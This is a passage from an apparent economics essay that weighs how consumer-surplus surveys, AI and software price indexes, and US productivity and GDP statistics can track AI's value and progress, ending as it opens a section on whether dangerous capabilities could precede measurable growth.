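Researchers can avoid this by making the offer binding. *How much is social media worth?* describes auctions in which people bid the payment they would need to stop using Facebook, and the researchers paid the winners to stop. Brynjolfsson and Collis have run binding versions of their own experiments for other products. Collis reports that binding offers for Facebook produced valuations 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. Applying that ratio to AI would raise the total to about $600 billion, but nobody has shown that it carries over from a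 social network, where leaving means losing touch with friends, to a chatbot.

A second correction lowers the estimate. People usually want much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The blogger stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, cites a 2002 review that put the average ratio at about seven to one, and argues for using the lower figure. Dividing by seven would reduce the $172 billion estimate to about $25 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues deliberately measured how much people would accept to give up AI, which is the standard way to value a loss, because their respondents already had access to it. But forecasting how much AI companies could one day charge requires knowing how much people would pay for AI, which may be several times less.

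Stevenc81 also points out that about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay $20 a month for it. This is compatible with the $124.50 valuation because the median user values AI at only about $11, and those who value it more can use the free version and would pay only for what the subscription adds. Some people pay much more than $20. The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers in the US spent an average of $63 in March 2026, compared with $22 at OpenAI.

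Payment records do suggest another problem with the survey, which may have reached unusually keen users. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used the card payments of 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% were paying one of four large AI providers in April 2026. If a little over half of adults use AI, that is about 5% of AI users. In the March survey, 25.5% of respondents said they had a paid subscription. The survey included subscriptions paid for by employers and the card data did not, but those subscriptions would have to explain a fivefold difference.

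Regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take the number of AI users from an outside survey, which corrects for having too many AI users in the sample but not for having too many regular ones. If people who take paid online surveys use AI more than other AI users do, their estimate of AI's total value is too high.

stevenc81's deduction for free substitutes, such as search engines and rival chatbots, is weaker. It would roughly halve the estimate, but respondents were considering the loss of all AI tools at once and knew they would still have a search engine. His point about work is better, because nearly half of respondents used AI in their jobs, and part of what they would lose is output that belongs to their employer.

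### Do users keep most of the value?

Collis and Brynjolfsson first made this claim in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their figures for 2024, $97 billion of surplus against about $7 billion of US revenue at four companies, which would give users 93% of the value. The 2026 paper compares its $172 billion estimate of American users' gains as of early 2026 with $14.2 billion, a July 2025 forecast of worldwide consumer revenue for 2025. The revenue figure is therefore for an earlier year, and it leaves out sales to businesses.

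By spring 2026 revenue was already higher. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumers provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and about 20% of Anthropic's at the start of the year. At run rates of roughly $25 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic, that comes to about $21 billion a year in consumer revenue. The table gives users' share of the combined value, which is surplus divided by surplus plus revenue.

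| Surplus of US users | Against the $14.2 billion forecast | Against $21 billion from consumers | Against all $55 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $172 billion, as published | 92% | 89% | 76% |
| $25 billion, after dividing by seven | 64% | 54% | 31% |

The last column understates the users' share for two reasons. The survey measures little of what firms gain from the AI they buy, and the surplus covers only the United States, while all three revenue figures are worldwide.

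Revenue is catching up with the estimated surplus, though. The two labs' combined run rate reached $131 billion at the end of October 2026, while the latest surplus estimate is $183 billion. Even if we accept that estimate, users' share of the two combined has fallen to 58% on the broadest comparison. Most of the new revenue came from businesses, so the fall doesn't mean that people at home are getting a worse deal.

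Brynjolfsson and colleagues see their result as consistent with Nordhaus's estimate for earlier innovations. But Nordhaus's figure is for profit, and by that measure the labs' share would be even lower, because OpenAI makes a loss.

Card payments provide better evidence that consumers will keep much of the gain. Egan and colleagues used them to estimate how people choose between AI services, and found that consumers were very sensitive to price and that someone who valued an OpenAI product usually valued Anthropic's too. Consumers cared much more about having AI than about which company sold it, so no company can charge for most of what AI is worth to them. Depending on the provider, only 20–45% of subscribers were still paying a year later, and more of them switched around major model releases. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, says business software companies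 typically retain 91% of their revenue each year, though he cautions that the two markets aren't directly comparable.

These results describe people who already pay, and they would change if one company built a model that rivals couldn't match. They support the direction of the claim but don't establish how large the effect is.

### Do valuations follow capability?

Competition between AI companies can erase their earnings but not consumer surplus. But a good signal should also rise when models improve, and the survey's evidence that consumer surplus does so is mixed.

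Between July 2025 and March 2026, the mean valuation rose by 27%. Over the same period, coding agents became useful and the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled. From March to July 2026, the run rate almost doubled while valuations fell slightly.

Sampling error could account for some of this. About 270 people received each offer in March 2026, and by a rough calculation, chance could move the mean by $13 in either direction. The 27% rise could then be anything from about 8% to 46%, and the slight fall after March may be noise. The median is even less stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.

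It is also unclear when the rise began. Collis's slides give a mean of $98 for the survey at the end of 2024, and the answers they list imply a median of about $3.40. The paper gives the same mean and median for July 2025. Valuations may not have changed in that half year, or both sources may be describing the same data. If the $98 dates from 2024, the rise took 15 months instead of eight.

The mean can also stay flat during rapid adoption while AI becomes more valuable to existing users, because late adopters of most products are less enthusiastic than early ones. For example, if the 16.5 million people who started using AI between the two surveys valued it at only $60 a month, the mean among earlier users would have risen 38%, to about $135.

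The most important limit of these valuations is that they depend on what people use chatbots for. In the March survey, 84% used them to look for information, about 55% for practical guidance and 54% for writing, but only 40% for technical help such as programming. A model that can work alone on software for a day does little for someone who wants a recipe. Large advances at the frontier can therefore leave most valuations unchanged, so forecasters will learn little about those advances from a survey of the general public.

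Blind comparisons of models' answers track capability more closely. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses votes from LMArena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better answer. It estimates from these votes how much people value each feature of an answer, and then how much better off they were with the models available in July 2025 than with those of July 2024. Estimated surplus per user rose by 38% if people choose the best model for every question, and by 54% if they stay with one company.

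For the average user, improvements in model intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain, and the rest came from style, such as tone, readability and formatting. Intelligence accounted for 71% of the gain in coding, but for practical guidance style mattered almost as much as intelligence. In writing and casual conversation, models with higher coding benchmark scores tended to give less popular answers. Caoui scaled his dollar estimates of $37 to $53 a month to the $98 survey result, so they aren't independent evidence. The percentages don't depend on the survey, but they are based on votes on single answers, so they exclude any gains from agents that work for hours on their own.

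## Prices of AI, of what it makes and of what it needs

Surveys of users rely on people's guesses about what they would accept, while prices come from real sales. Prices also reflect gains that competition removes from profits. In the earlier example, once every firm had the $80 process, the extra profit was gone, but the price had fallen by the full $20 saving.

### Productivity from prices alone

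Economists can calculate productivity growth without counting any output. Suppose competition holds a firm to the normal return on its capital. If we treat that return as the cost of capital, the firm's sales equal what it pays for its inputs:

P × Y = w × L + r × K,

where P is the price of its product, Y the quantity, w the hourly wage, L the hours worked, r the yearly cost of a unit of capital and K the amount of capital. For small changes, the growth of a product is the sum of the growth of its parts, so

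growth of P + growth of Y = labour's share × (growth of w + growth of L) + capital's share × (growth of r + growth of K).

Putting the quantities on the left and the prices on the right gives

growth of Y − labour's share × growth of L − capital's share × growth of K = labour's share × growth of w + capital's share × growth of r − growth of P.

Total factor productivity growth, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it, can also be measured from prices alone. It equals the growth in the prices of a firm's inputs minus the growth in the price of its product. If two industries hire similar workers and equipment in the same markets, their input prices cancel out, and the gap between their product price changes equals the gap in their productivity growth.

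When competition cut the translation bureau's price from $100 to $65 while wages and rent stayed the same, the bureau's output per unit of input rose by a factor of 100/65, or 54%. The earlier table gave 64% because it did not count the bureau's $10 of earnings per document as a cost.

The method fails when profit margins change. If the bureau had kept its price at $100, the formula would have shown no gain, and the whole saving would have appeared as profit. Nordhaus's estimates suggest that, on average, prices should reflect at least 90% of a cost saving. A sudden shortage or a price war can still outweigh the effect of technology on prices for a few years.

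### The price of a fixed level of performance

A better model often launches at its predecessor's price per token, so a useful index has to track the price of a fixed level of performance.

Epoch AI looks for the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score at each date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) applied this method to five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and found that the price of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

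In that example, the price fell about 80-fold a year, far faster than the average. Prices fell 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until rivals catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking margins, which the price formula would wrongly count as technical progress. Rates also varied by subject, from 7–10-fold a year on game puzzles to 16–19-fold in mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which also holds benchmark performance fixed, found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year.

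Other methods give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices for text and code models and compared two kinds of index between January 2025 and July 2026. A matched-model index, the kind that statistical agencies normally use, follows the price of each existing model from month to month. It fell by only 7% a year, because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Zhu's other index is hedonic, meaning that it estimates how price depends on quality:

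log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect.

Here capability combines scores on 64 benchmarks, and β is the extra price that a more capable model commands. The month effects measure the price of a model of constant capability, which fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 40%. The average list price rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, but the gain in capability, valued at β, was worth 0.58 a year, so the whole decline came from better models.

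Faults in the benchmarks therefore affect any hedonic index built on them. Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, because models may have seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the calculation it cut the yearly price decline from 59% to 32%. The price index can change more than the ranking because it also depends on the size of the gaps between models.

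Zhu estimates that AI prices fall 1.7-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates 13-fold. Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score, while Zhu averages prices across all models on sale, including many that few people use. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu's method showed prices falling sevenfold when every model counted equally and more than 20-fold when models were weighted by use. Zhu also measures the price per token, so his index misses savings from models that need fewer tokens for a task. His estimates of the price per completed task were too uncertain to show whether it rose or fell.

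These estimates leave out part of the cost of getting work done. A firm also pays for failed attempts and for staff who check the results, and those costs probably fall more slowly than the price of a benchmark answer. Buyers may also pay less than the list price, because AI companies give large customers discounts and rarely publish them.

In an online comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr asked how much of the fall in prices comes from AI companies selling at a loss. Subsidies can't explain the recent decline if Dylan Patel is right that the labs went from selling answers at a loss to earning large margins on them. The labs' costs would then have fallen even faster than their prices.

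The most serious limit of these indexes for forecasting capabilities is that they need an earlier price for comparison, and there is none when a model does something no earlier model could do. They measure how fast an existing ability becomes cheap, which helps predict when people will use it widely, but they are little help in predicting which abilities will come next.

### What flat revenue can hide

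Dividing revenue by a price index gives a measure of how much AI customers are buying. If prices fall by a factor k each year, then over t months

growth factor of volume = growth factor of revenue × k^(t/12).

OpenAI's revenue was flat for about two months in the autumn of 2026. With k = 13, the company would have sold 53% more AI for the same money (13^(2/12) ≈ 1.53). The table shows how much this result depends on the index.

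| Price index | Yearly price fall | Implied rise in volume over two flat months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cheapest route to a fixed score | 13-fold | 53% |
| *The Price of Progress*, same performance | 5- to 10-fold | 31–47% |
| OECD index of several kinds of AI model, March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4-fold | 16% |
| OECD index of language models, January 2024 to April 2026 | about 2-fold | 12% |
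| Zhu, hedonic | 1.7-fold | 9% |
| Zhu, matched models | 1.07-fold | 1% |

The 53% overstates the growth because customers mostly pay for new models, while Epoch AI's index tracks the price of performance that already exists. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that OpenRouter customers take up new models quickly and that use of each one settles within weeks. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell. The average stayed fairly flat because firms upgrade to more intelligent models. On the intelligence scale Demirer and colleagues used, the median model, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year.

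Suppose a law firm spends $1,000 a month on the newest model in both September and November. By November it could buy September's performance for about $650. If it stays with the newest model at an unchanged price, it gets the same number of answers, and they are somewhat better. The 53% measures what the firm could have bought, not what it bought. If customers spent only a fifth of their money on work for which September's performance was still good enough, and bought more of that work as it got cheaper, volume would rise by about 11%, not counting the value of the better answers.

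The value of the better answers is hard to estimate. If a firm believed that the cheaper model was as good as September's and still turned down a $350 saving, it must have valued the improvement at $350 or more. But many customers don't seem to believe that the cheaper models are as good, since most use still goes to private models even though open-weight ones with similar benchmark scores are far cheaper. For these customers, a cheaper model with the same score is a different product, so the price of what they buy has fallen by much less than 13-fold.

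Adjusting revenue for falling prices also makes less difference in some periods than a constant yearly rate of decline implies. Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first entered the data, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled over roughly the same months. By this measure, customers were buying more AI, and revenue did not understate the growth.

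### Prices of what AI helps make

The prices of goods and services made with AI don't depend on benchmarks. If AI cuts the cost of writing software, and software firms compete, software should become cheaper relative to other things.

Official indexes show that software prices have recently risen. The US price index for consumer software and accessories fell by about 5.3% a year for 25 years, but rose by about 20% between November 2025 and March 2026, an annualized rate of 73%. In June it was 17% higher than a year earlier, a record, according to the brokerage Charles Schwab (2026). *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) reports that the prices software publishers charge for applications rose by 8.5% in the year to May, the most since the series began in 1998.

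Some of this increase is probably a measurement error. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a Federal Reserve staff note, identify three problems:

- The index includes flash drives, although the spending category to which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) applies it does not. Best-selling flash drives became about 70% more expensive in those months, because data centres were buying up memory chips. Barbarino and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the index's rise to this mismatch.
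- Many software companies now include AI features in a fixed subscription. When customers use these features more, the company's computing costs go up and it may raise the subscription price. Customers are then paying more because they use more AI, but the index treats the whole increase as inflation.
- The index makes no explicit adjustment for quality, so a spreadsheet program that gains an AI assistant and a higher price simply looks more expensive.

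To see how much quality could matter, Barbarino and colleagues took the average improvement of three families of AI models on 117 benchmark comparisons, which was 39.4% over the four months. If a quarter of that improvement reached ordinary software, adjusting for it and removing flash drives would shrink the 73% rise to 22%. If half did, the rise would shrink to 1%. Nobody knows the right fraction, and the estimated price rise depends heavily on it. Adjusting prices with benchmarks also defeats the purpose for a forecaster who wants to use software prices to check the benchmarks.

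Part of the rise is real. Barbarino and colleagues think that AI is competing with ordinary software for data-centre capacity, which makes online programs more expensive to run. AI can therefore raise software prices by making computing scarce, even as it lowers the cost of writing code. The index also misses some of the savings. When a firm builds its own program with coding agents, as many in McKinsey's survey had done, the cost of that software may fall sharply, but no publisher sells the program, so statisticians have no price to record.

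Legal work should be a good test because much of it is reading and writing. But the consumer price index for legal services was mostly unpublished after 2023 and last appeared for September 2024. The unpublished figures have since moved erratically, according to the *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) from BEA, which compiles the US national accounts. BEA has replaced them from 2024 onwards with an index based on the prices that law firms charge households. It may therefore be unclear whether legal fees fell sharply in 2025.

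Customer support raises a different difficulty, because many companies provide it themselves and don't charge for it. If a bank's chatbot halves the cost of answering questions and support is 4% of the bank's costs, passing on the full saving would lower its fees by about 2%, which a change in interest rates could easily hide. Specialist call centres do charge, so their contract prices would be a better signal.

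Translation bureaus charge by the document, so the effect should be easier to see. But customers may move from fully human translation to a cheaper service in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. An index that tracks each service's price separately would miss this saving, just as Zhu's matched-model index misses most of the fall in AI prices. The most useful evidence would be the average price customers pay for a finished document of acceptable quality, however it was translated.

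### Prices of what AI needs

The price increases for the equipment AI depends on are much clearer. O'Trakoun's figures come from the US producer price index, which tracks what manufacturers and service firms charge.

| Product or service | Latest yearly rise reported | Previous record |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 26.0% (April 2026) | highest since the series began in 1984 |
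| Computers and peripheral equipment | 7.8% (February 2026) | highest since the series began in 1995 |
| Switchgear, which controls electrical power | over 10% | near the peak of the pandemic shortages |
| Engineering for power and utility projects | 7.3% (May 2026) | highest since the series began in 2009 |

Shoppers are paying more as well. According to Schwab, Apple raised MacBook and iPad prices by 17–25% in June 2026 and blamed demand for memory and storage.

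These prices appear monthly and don't depend on which AI company is ahead, so they are a good measure of how hard the whole industry is trying to expand. But they reflect expected sales of AI as well as its present usefulness, and they depend just as much on how quickly suppliers can build factories. Memory could become cheap again because new factories open, even if AI is improving faster than ever, or more expensive because one factory closes.

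The price formula is misleading in such a shortage. If chip makers' input prices had not changed, a 26% rise in chip prices would imply that their productivity had fallen by about a fifth. Most likely, their profit margins have risen instead. For AI itself, higher input prices mean that a given fall in price reflects more technical progress. If the price of AI fell 13-fold in a year while all of its inputs became 26% more expensive, output per unit of input would have risen by a factor of 13 × 1.26, or about 16.

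### Why AI's share of spending may stay small

Large price declines can shrink an industry's share of the economy. The economist William Baumol explained the process in the 1960s with the example of live music. A string quartet takes as long to perform as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' wages have to keep up with factory wages, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Baumol called this the *cost disease*. It can shift spending away from the industries where productivity is growing fastest.

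A simple example is an economy in which 100 equally paid workers produce paperwork and nursing care. At first each worker can make one unit of either. People want equal amounts of the two whatever their prices, and AI raises productivity only in paperwork.

| Paperwork per worker | Price of paperwork relative to care | Units of each produced | Paperwork's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50% |
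| 10 | 0.1 | 91 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9 | 0.1% |

The first tenfold improvement raises total output by 82%. The next hundredfold improvement adds only another 10%, because almost everyone already works in care. During that second improvement, paperwork's share of spending falls from 9% to 0.1%. A forecaster who judged AI by that share would conclude that it was becoming unimportant, while paperwork's relative price would reflect all of AI's progress.

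This result depends on people not wanting much more paperwork when it becomes cheap. If the elasticity were above 1, as in the earlier example, a price cut would increase spending on paperwork and its share would grow. AI may also learn to do part of the caring work, which would move that part into the cheap sector and raise the economy's output again. A small share of spending can therefore mean either that AI does little or that it does a great deal very cheaply, and we can only tell which by looking at prices and quantities together.

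The cost disease also complicates forecasts that extrapolate AI revenue. Greenblatt and Erdil valued remote work at today's wages, about $20 trillion a year. If AI made that work as cheap as the paperwork in the table, customers might never spend that much on it, and AI companies' revenue could level off far below the forecast even though the models could do all of the work.

### Inflation, free products and changing indexes

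Prices in dollars can hide progress when all prices are rising. If the translation bureau charges $100 a document for two years while wages, rents and its other costs rise by 4%, the formula gives productivity growth of 4% even though the price hasn't changed. Forecasters should therefore compare prices with input costs, or at least with prices elsewhere in the economy.

AI has begun to affect the general price level. Carollo and colleagues found that higher prices for data-centre inputs and software raised headline inflation. In the short run, AI can therefore raise the average price level that a forecaster would use as the baseline for measuring the savings from AI.

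Free products cause a different problem, because a price of zero cannot fall when the model improves. If a company puts a much better model in its free service, no price index based on spending will change, although millions of users are better off.

Statisticians also revise their methods, sometimes after the period that interests a forecaster. BEA's 2026 update introduced new indexes for consumer software and legal services. Software makes up about 1.2% of BEA's consumer price measure but only 0.035% of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, both excluding food and energy. The same rise in software prices therefore adds more than 30 times as much to BEA's measure of inflation.

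## Productivity and GDP statistics

Statisticians measure growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use, by adding up spending and using price indexes to remove the effect of price changes. Productivity figures compare that output with the inputs used. These national figures should include gains that went to a firm's customers, workers or suppliers, whereas the firm's accounts show only what it kept.

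### How statisticians compile the figures

*Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), explains how the agency measures the output and hours used to calculate labour productivity. Output is GDP minus the output of government, non-profit organisations and households, which leaves about 77% of GDP. The headline figure also excludes farms. BLS takes hours mainly from a monthly survey of employers, subtracts paid leave and adds off-the-clock work. It uses a household survey for the self-employed.

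TFP also requires estimates of capital, from office buildings to computers. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly *Total Factor Productivity* series subtracts an estimate of changes in *utilisation*, or how intensively staff and machines are used. In busy periods staff work harder and machines run for longer, so output rises without any new technology.

As in the translation bureau example, the split of a gain between profit and lower prices hardly affects either measure, provided the price index records the price cut. The split shows up instead in labour's share of output, which was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

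Measured TFP growth depends slightly on how income is split between labour and capital, because statisticians weight each input by its share of income. If labour's share fell from 60% to 53% while capital grew by 3% a year and hours by 0.4%, the heavier weight on capital would lower measured TFP growth by about 0.2 percentage points, with no change in technology.

### The newest figures

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, as output rose and hours hardly rose. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* puts average productivity growth for business at 2.5% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2026. The average was 1.5% in 2005–22 and 3.3% in 1996–2004.

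AI is unlikely to have caused most of the pickup, which began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before firms could have done much with it. Growth then slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, while the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also attributed the pickup mostly to factors that predate generative AI, although they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

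Early estimates are also unreliable. BLS first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and by November had raised it to 2.1%, because output was stronger than it had thought. In an earlier revision, BLS raised measured productivity by lowering its count of hours for six quarters in a row without changing its output estimates.

The San Francisco Fed's quarterly figures can be averaged to show where the growth in the year to mid-2026 came from.

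| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and a changing mix of workers | 0.9 |
| Higher utilisation of workers and equipment | 1.5 |
| Everything else, including technology | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The table doesn't support the idea that better technology drove the growth. Technology probably didn't get worse, though. Utilisation is hard to estimate, and the "everything else" figure swung from 2.4% to −2.2% at an annual rate within four quarters.

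*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers another explanation. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover quickly, and afterwards let hours shrink. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that kept the most surplus labour. Six measures of exposure to AI, one built from about two million conversations with Claude, predicted neither that slowdown nor faster productivity growth. However, the industry productivity data end in 2024, about a year before coding agents became useful, so they can't rule out a later effect.

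The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) is a little more hopeful. It uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a long period of fast growth. At the end of 2025, that chance was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. When the researchers used only data up to 1997, the results were similarly unclear, and labour productivity again gave the higher estimate, even though the computer boom had already begun.

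### Fast growth in the information sector

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The sector's growth has averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so the latest rate is about six percentage points above its average.

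This is compatible with the Federal Reserve staff's finding. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so the sector makes up roughly 7% of the economy. Six extra percentage points of growth there would add at most about 0.4 points to national productivity growth, which would be noticeable but not enough to explain the national pickup.

It is also unclear how much of the growth came from *using* AI. The St. Louis Fed says AI may have contributed but doesn't test for it. Carollo and colleagues found that the companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. If the sector grew partly because a few labs with small staffs sold much more AI, the figure partly duplicates the evidence from their revenue. Data centres also raise output per worker, because they need a lot of equipment and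 few people. Unlike output per worker, a TFP index for the sector would separate that effect from better technology.

### What data-centre building adds to GDP

The AI boom is much easier to see in investment than in GDP. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that data-centre building has raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3%.

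Most of the gap is due to imports. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That is 1.3% of GDP above the earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, which count as investment but are subtracted from GDP because they are produced abroad. The remaining quarter is worth about 0.3% of GDP. The accompanying rise in share prices makes households richer and encourages them to spend, which brings the total to 0.6%.

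Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. The year before, in a much-quoted calculation reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he had left out investment in data centres and information technology and found that the economy barely grew in the first half of 2025. But without the boom, imports would also have been lower, and lower interest rates might have supported other investment, such as housing. The simulation accounts for these effects, though Furman stresses that it is one model and not the definitive answer.

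Neither estimate measures how useful AI is. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, $7.5 billion of it on imported equipment, GDP rises by $2.5 billion during construction, even if the computers then stand idle. In Furman's model, if the building boom and the gains in share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a point lower the next year, although no AI model would have become less capable. Furman leaves productivity gains from AI out of the estimate, and thinks the signs of them are "debatable and not large".

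### A formula for forecasting the gain

Economists often forecast AI's effect on productivity with a short formula:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

A cost saving frees inputs in proportion to how much the economy spends on the task. If translation made up 0.1% of the economy and its costs fell by 39%, as they did at the translation bureau, the economy could produce the same output with 0.039% fewer inputs.

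Two 2024 papers used this formula and got results that differ by a factor of ten. Daron Acemoglu forecast a gain of 0.66% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs. The share of tasks affected is the share exposed to AI times the fraction of those tasks that are profitable to automate. The cost saving is the saving on labour times labour's share of the cost. The last column below shows Acemoglu's result when one of his inputs at a time is replaced with Aghion and Bunel's.

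| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's gain with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Part of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Average labour saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

Acemoglu's estimate is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066. The largest difference between the estimates is in the share of exposed tasks, which accounts for a factor of three. The profitable share accounts for a factor of 2.2, and the other two inputs together account for about 1.6.

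Progress in capability would most directly raise the exposed share, because models could do new kinds of work. It could also increase the saving on each task. The profitable share depends more on the price of AI and the cost of fitting it into a firm. Both papers appeared in 2024, when the same models were on sale, so their disagreement about exposure is mainly about how to count tasks, not how fast AI is improving.

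The formula also limits how much AI can add by getting better at the same tasks. If AI did all of Acemoglu's exposed tasks at no cost, the gain would be 0.20 × 0.535, or 10.7%, which is about 1% a year over ten years. Much faster growth would require AI to spread to many more tasks, including physical ones, or to do something the formula leaves out, such as inventing new products or speeding up research.

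A 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues shows how much the gain grows when the inputs rise together. In its modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks and the gain is 0.7% by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI affects 50% of tasks, is used for 60% of the work within them and saves far more each time, and the gain is 13.4%, or about 2.1% a year.

National statistics could help to choose between these forecasts, but only slowly. Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The revision to the second quarter of 2026 alone changed the level of output per hour by about 0.17%, more than two years of that effect. The 0.68 points a year that Aghion and Bunel forecast should be visible in the data within several years if nothing else changes the trend.

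### The productivity J-curve

AI could also be progressing despite weak productivity figures if it is following the J-curve that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described in 2021. Statisticians count the hours firms spend reorganising but mostly leave out the resulting asset, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop making units and reorganise the firm around AI. Those ten then return to their normal work, and each of the 100 workers produces 25% more than before.

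| Year | Units sold | Measured output per worker (start = 100) | With reorganisation counted at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 125 | 125 | 125 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and jumps by 39% in the third, when the actual improvement is 25%. Even that 25% is partly a return on the 20 worker-years the firm invested. Adding hidden investment to the TFP formula gives a rough rule for the error:

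true growth − measured growth = (hidden investment's share of output × its growth) − (hidden assets' share of income × their growth).

The error is positive while investment is growing quickly and firms have few assets. It turns negative once they have built up the assets and invest less in new ones.

The J-curve theory is hard for forecasters to use because it can explain almost any result, with low productivity taken as a sign that firms are investing and high productivity as a sign that the investment has paid off. The low TFP of early 2026 is as consistent with the bottom of a J-curve as with a technology that has had little effect so far.

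Researchers could test the theory by measuring the hidden investment. By the rule above, such investment must rise by about 1% of GDP, or $340 billion, to hide one percentage point of growth in a single year. At $100,000 per worker, that equals a year's work by 3.4 million people. Hiding another point the next year would require a further rise of the same size. Surveys of how staff spend their time could detect an effort that large. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which makes it doubtful that so much reorganisation is already under way.

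Comparing firms is a second way to test the J-curve. Firms that adopted AI early and reorganised should fall behind similar firms at first and then overtake them. If, after several years, they were doing no better than firms that only bought subscriptions, the J-curve would be the wrong explanation. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) cites a 2025 Census Bureau paper as confirming the pattern in early industrial uses of AI. That finding supports the J-curve within firms but doesn't show that it is large enough to affect the whole economy.

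A deadline would also help test the J-curve explanation. Stephen Messer, who founded an AI company, expects AI's gains to reach the productivity statistics in five to eight years, compared with 15 for computers. Counting from ChatGPT's release, that means between late 2027 and late 2030. If measured productivity were still ordinary in 2031, and firms had stopped increasing their spending on reorganisation, it would be hard to keep attributing the lack of gains to the J-curve.

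### Could decisive capabilities come before growth?

Even perfect statistics might arrive too late for someone worried about dangerous AI. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo objected to the common practice of describing AI's arrival in terms of economic growth. One definition he criticised counts AI as transformative if it could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Another counts a transition to powerful AI as slow if world output doubles within four years, which means growth of 19% a year, before it first doubles within one year.

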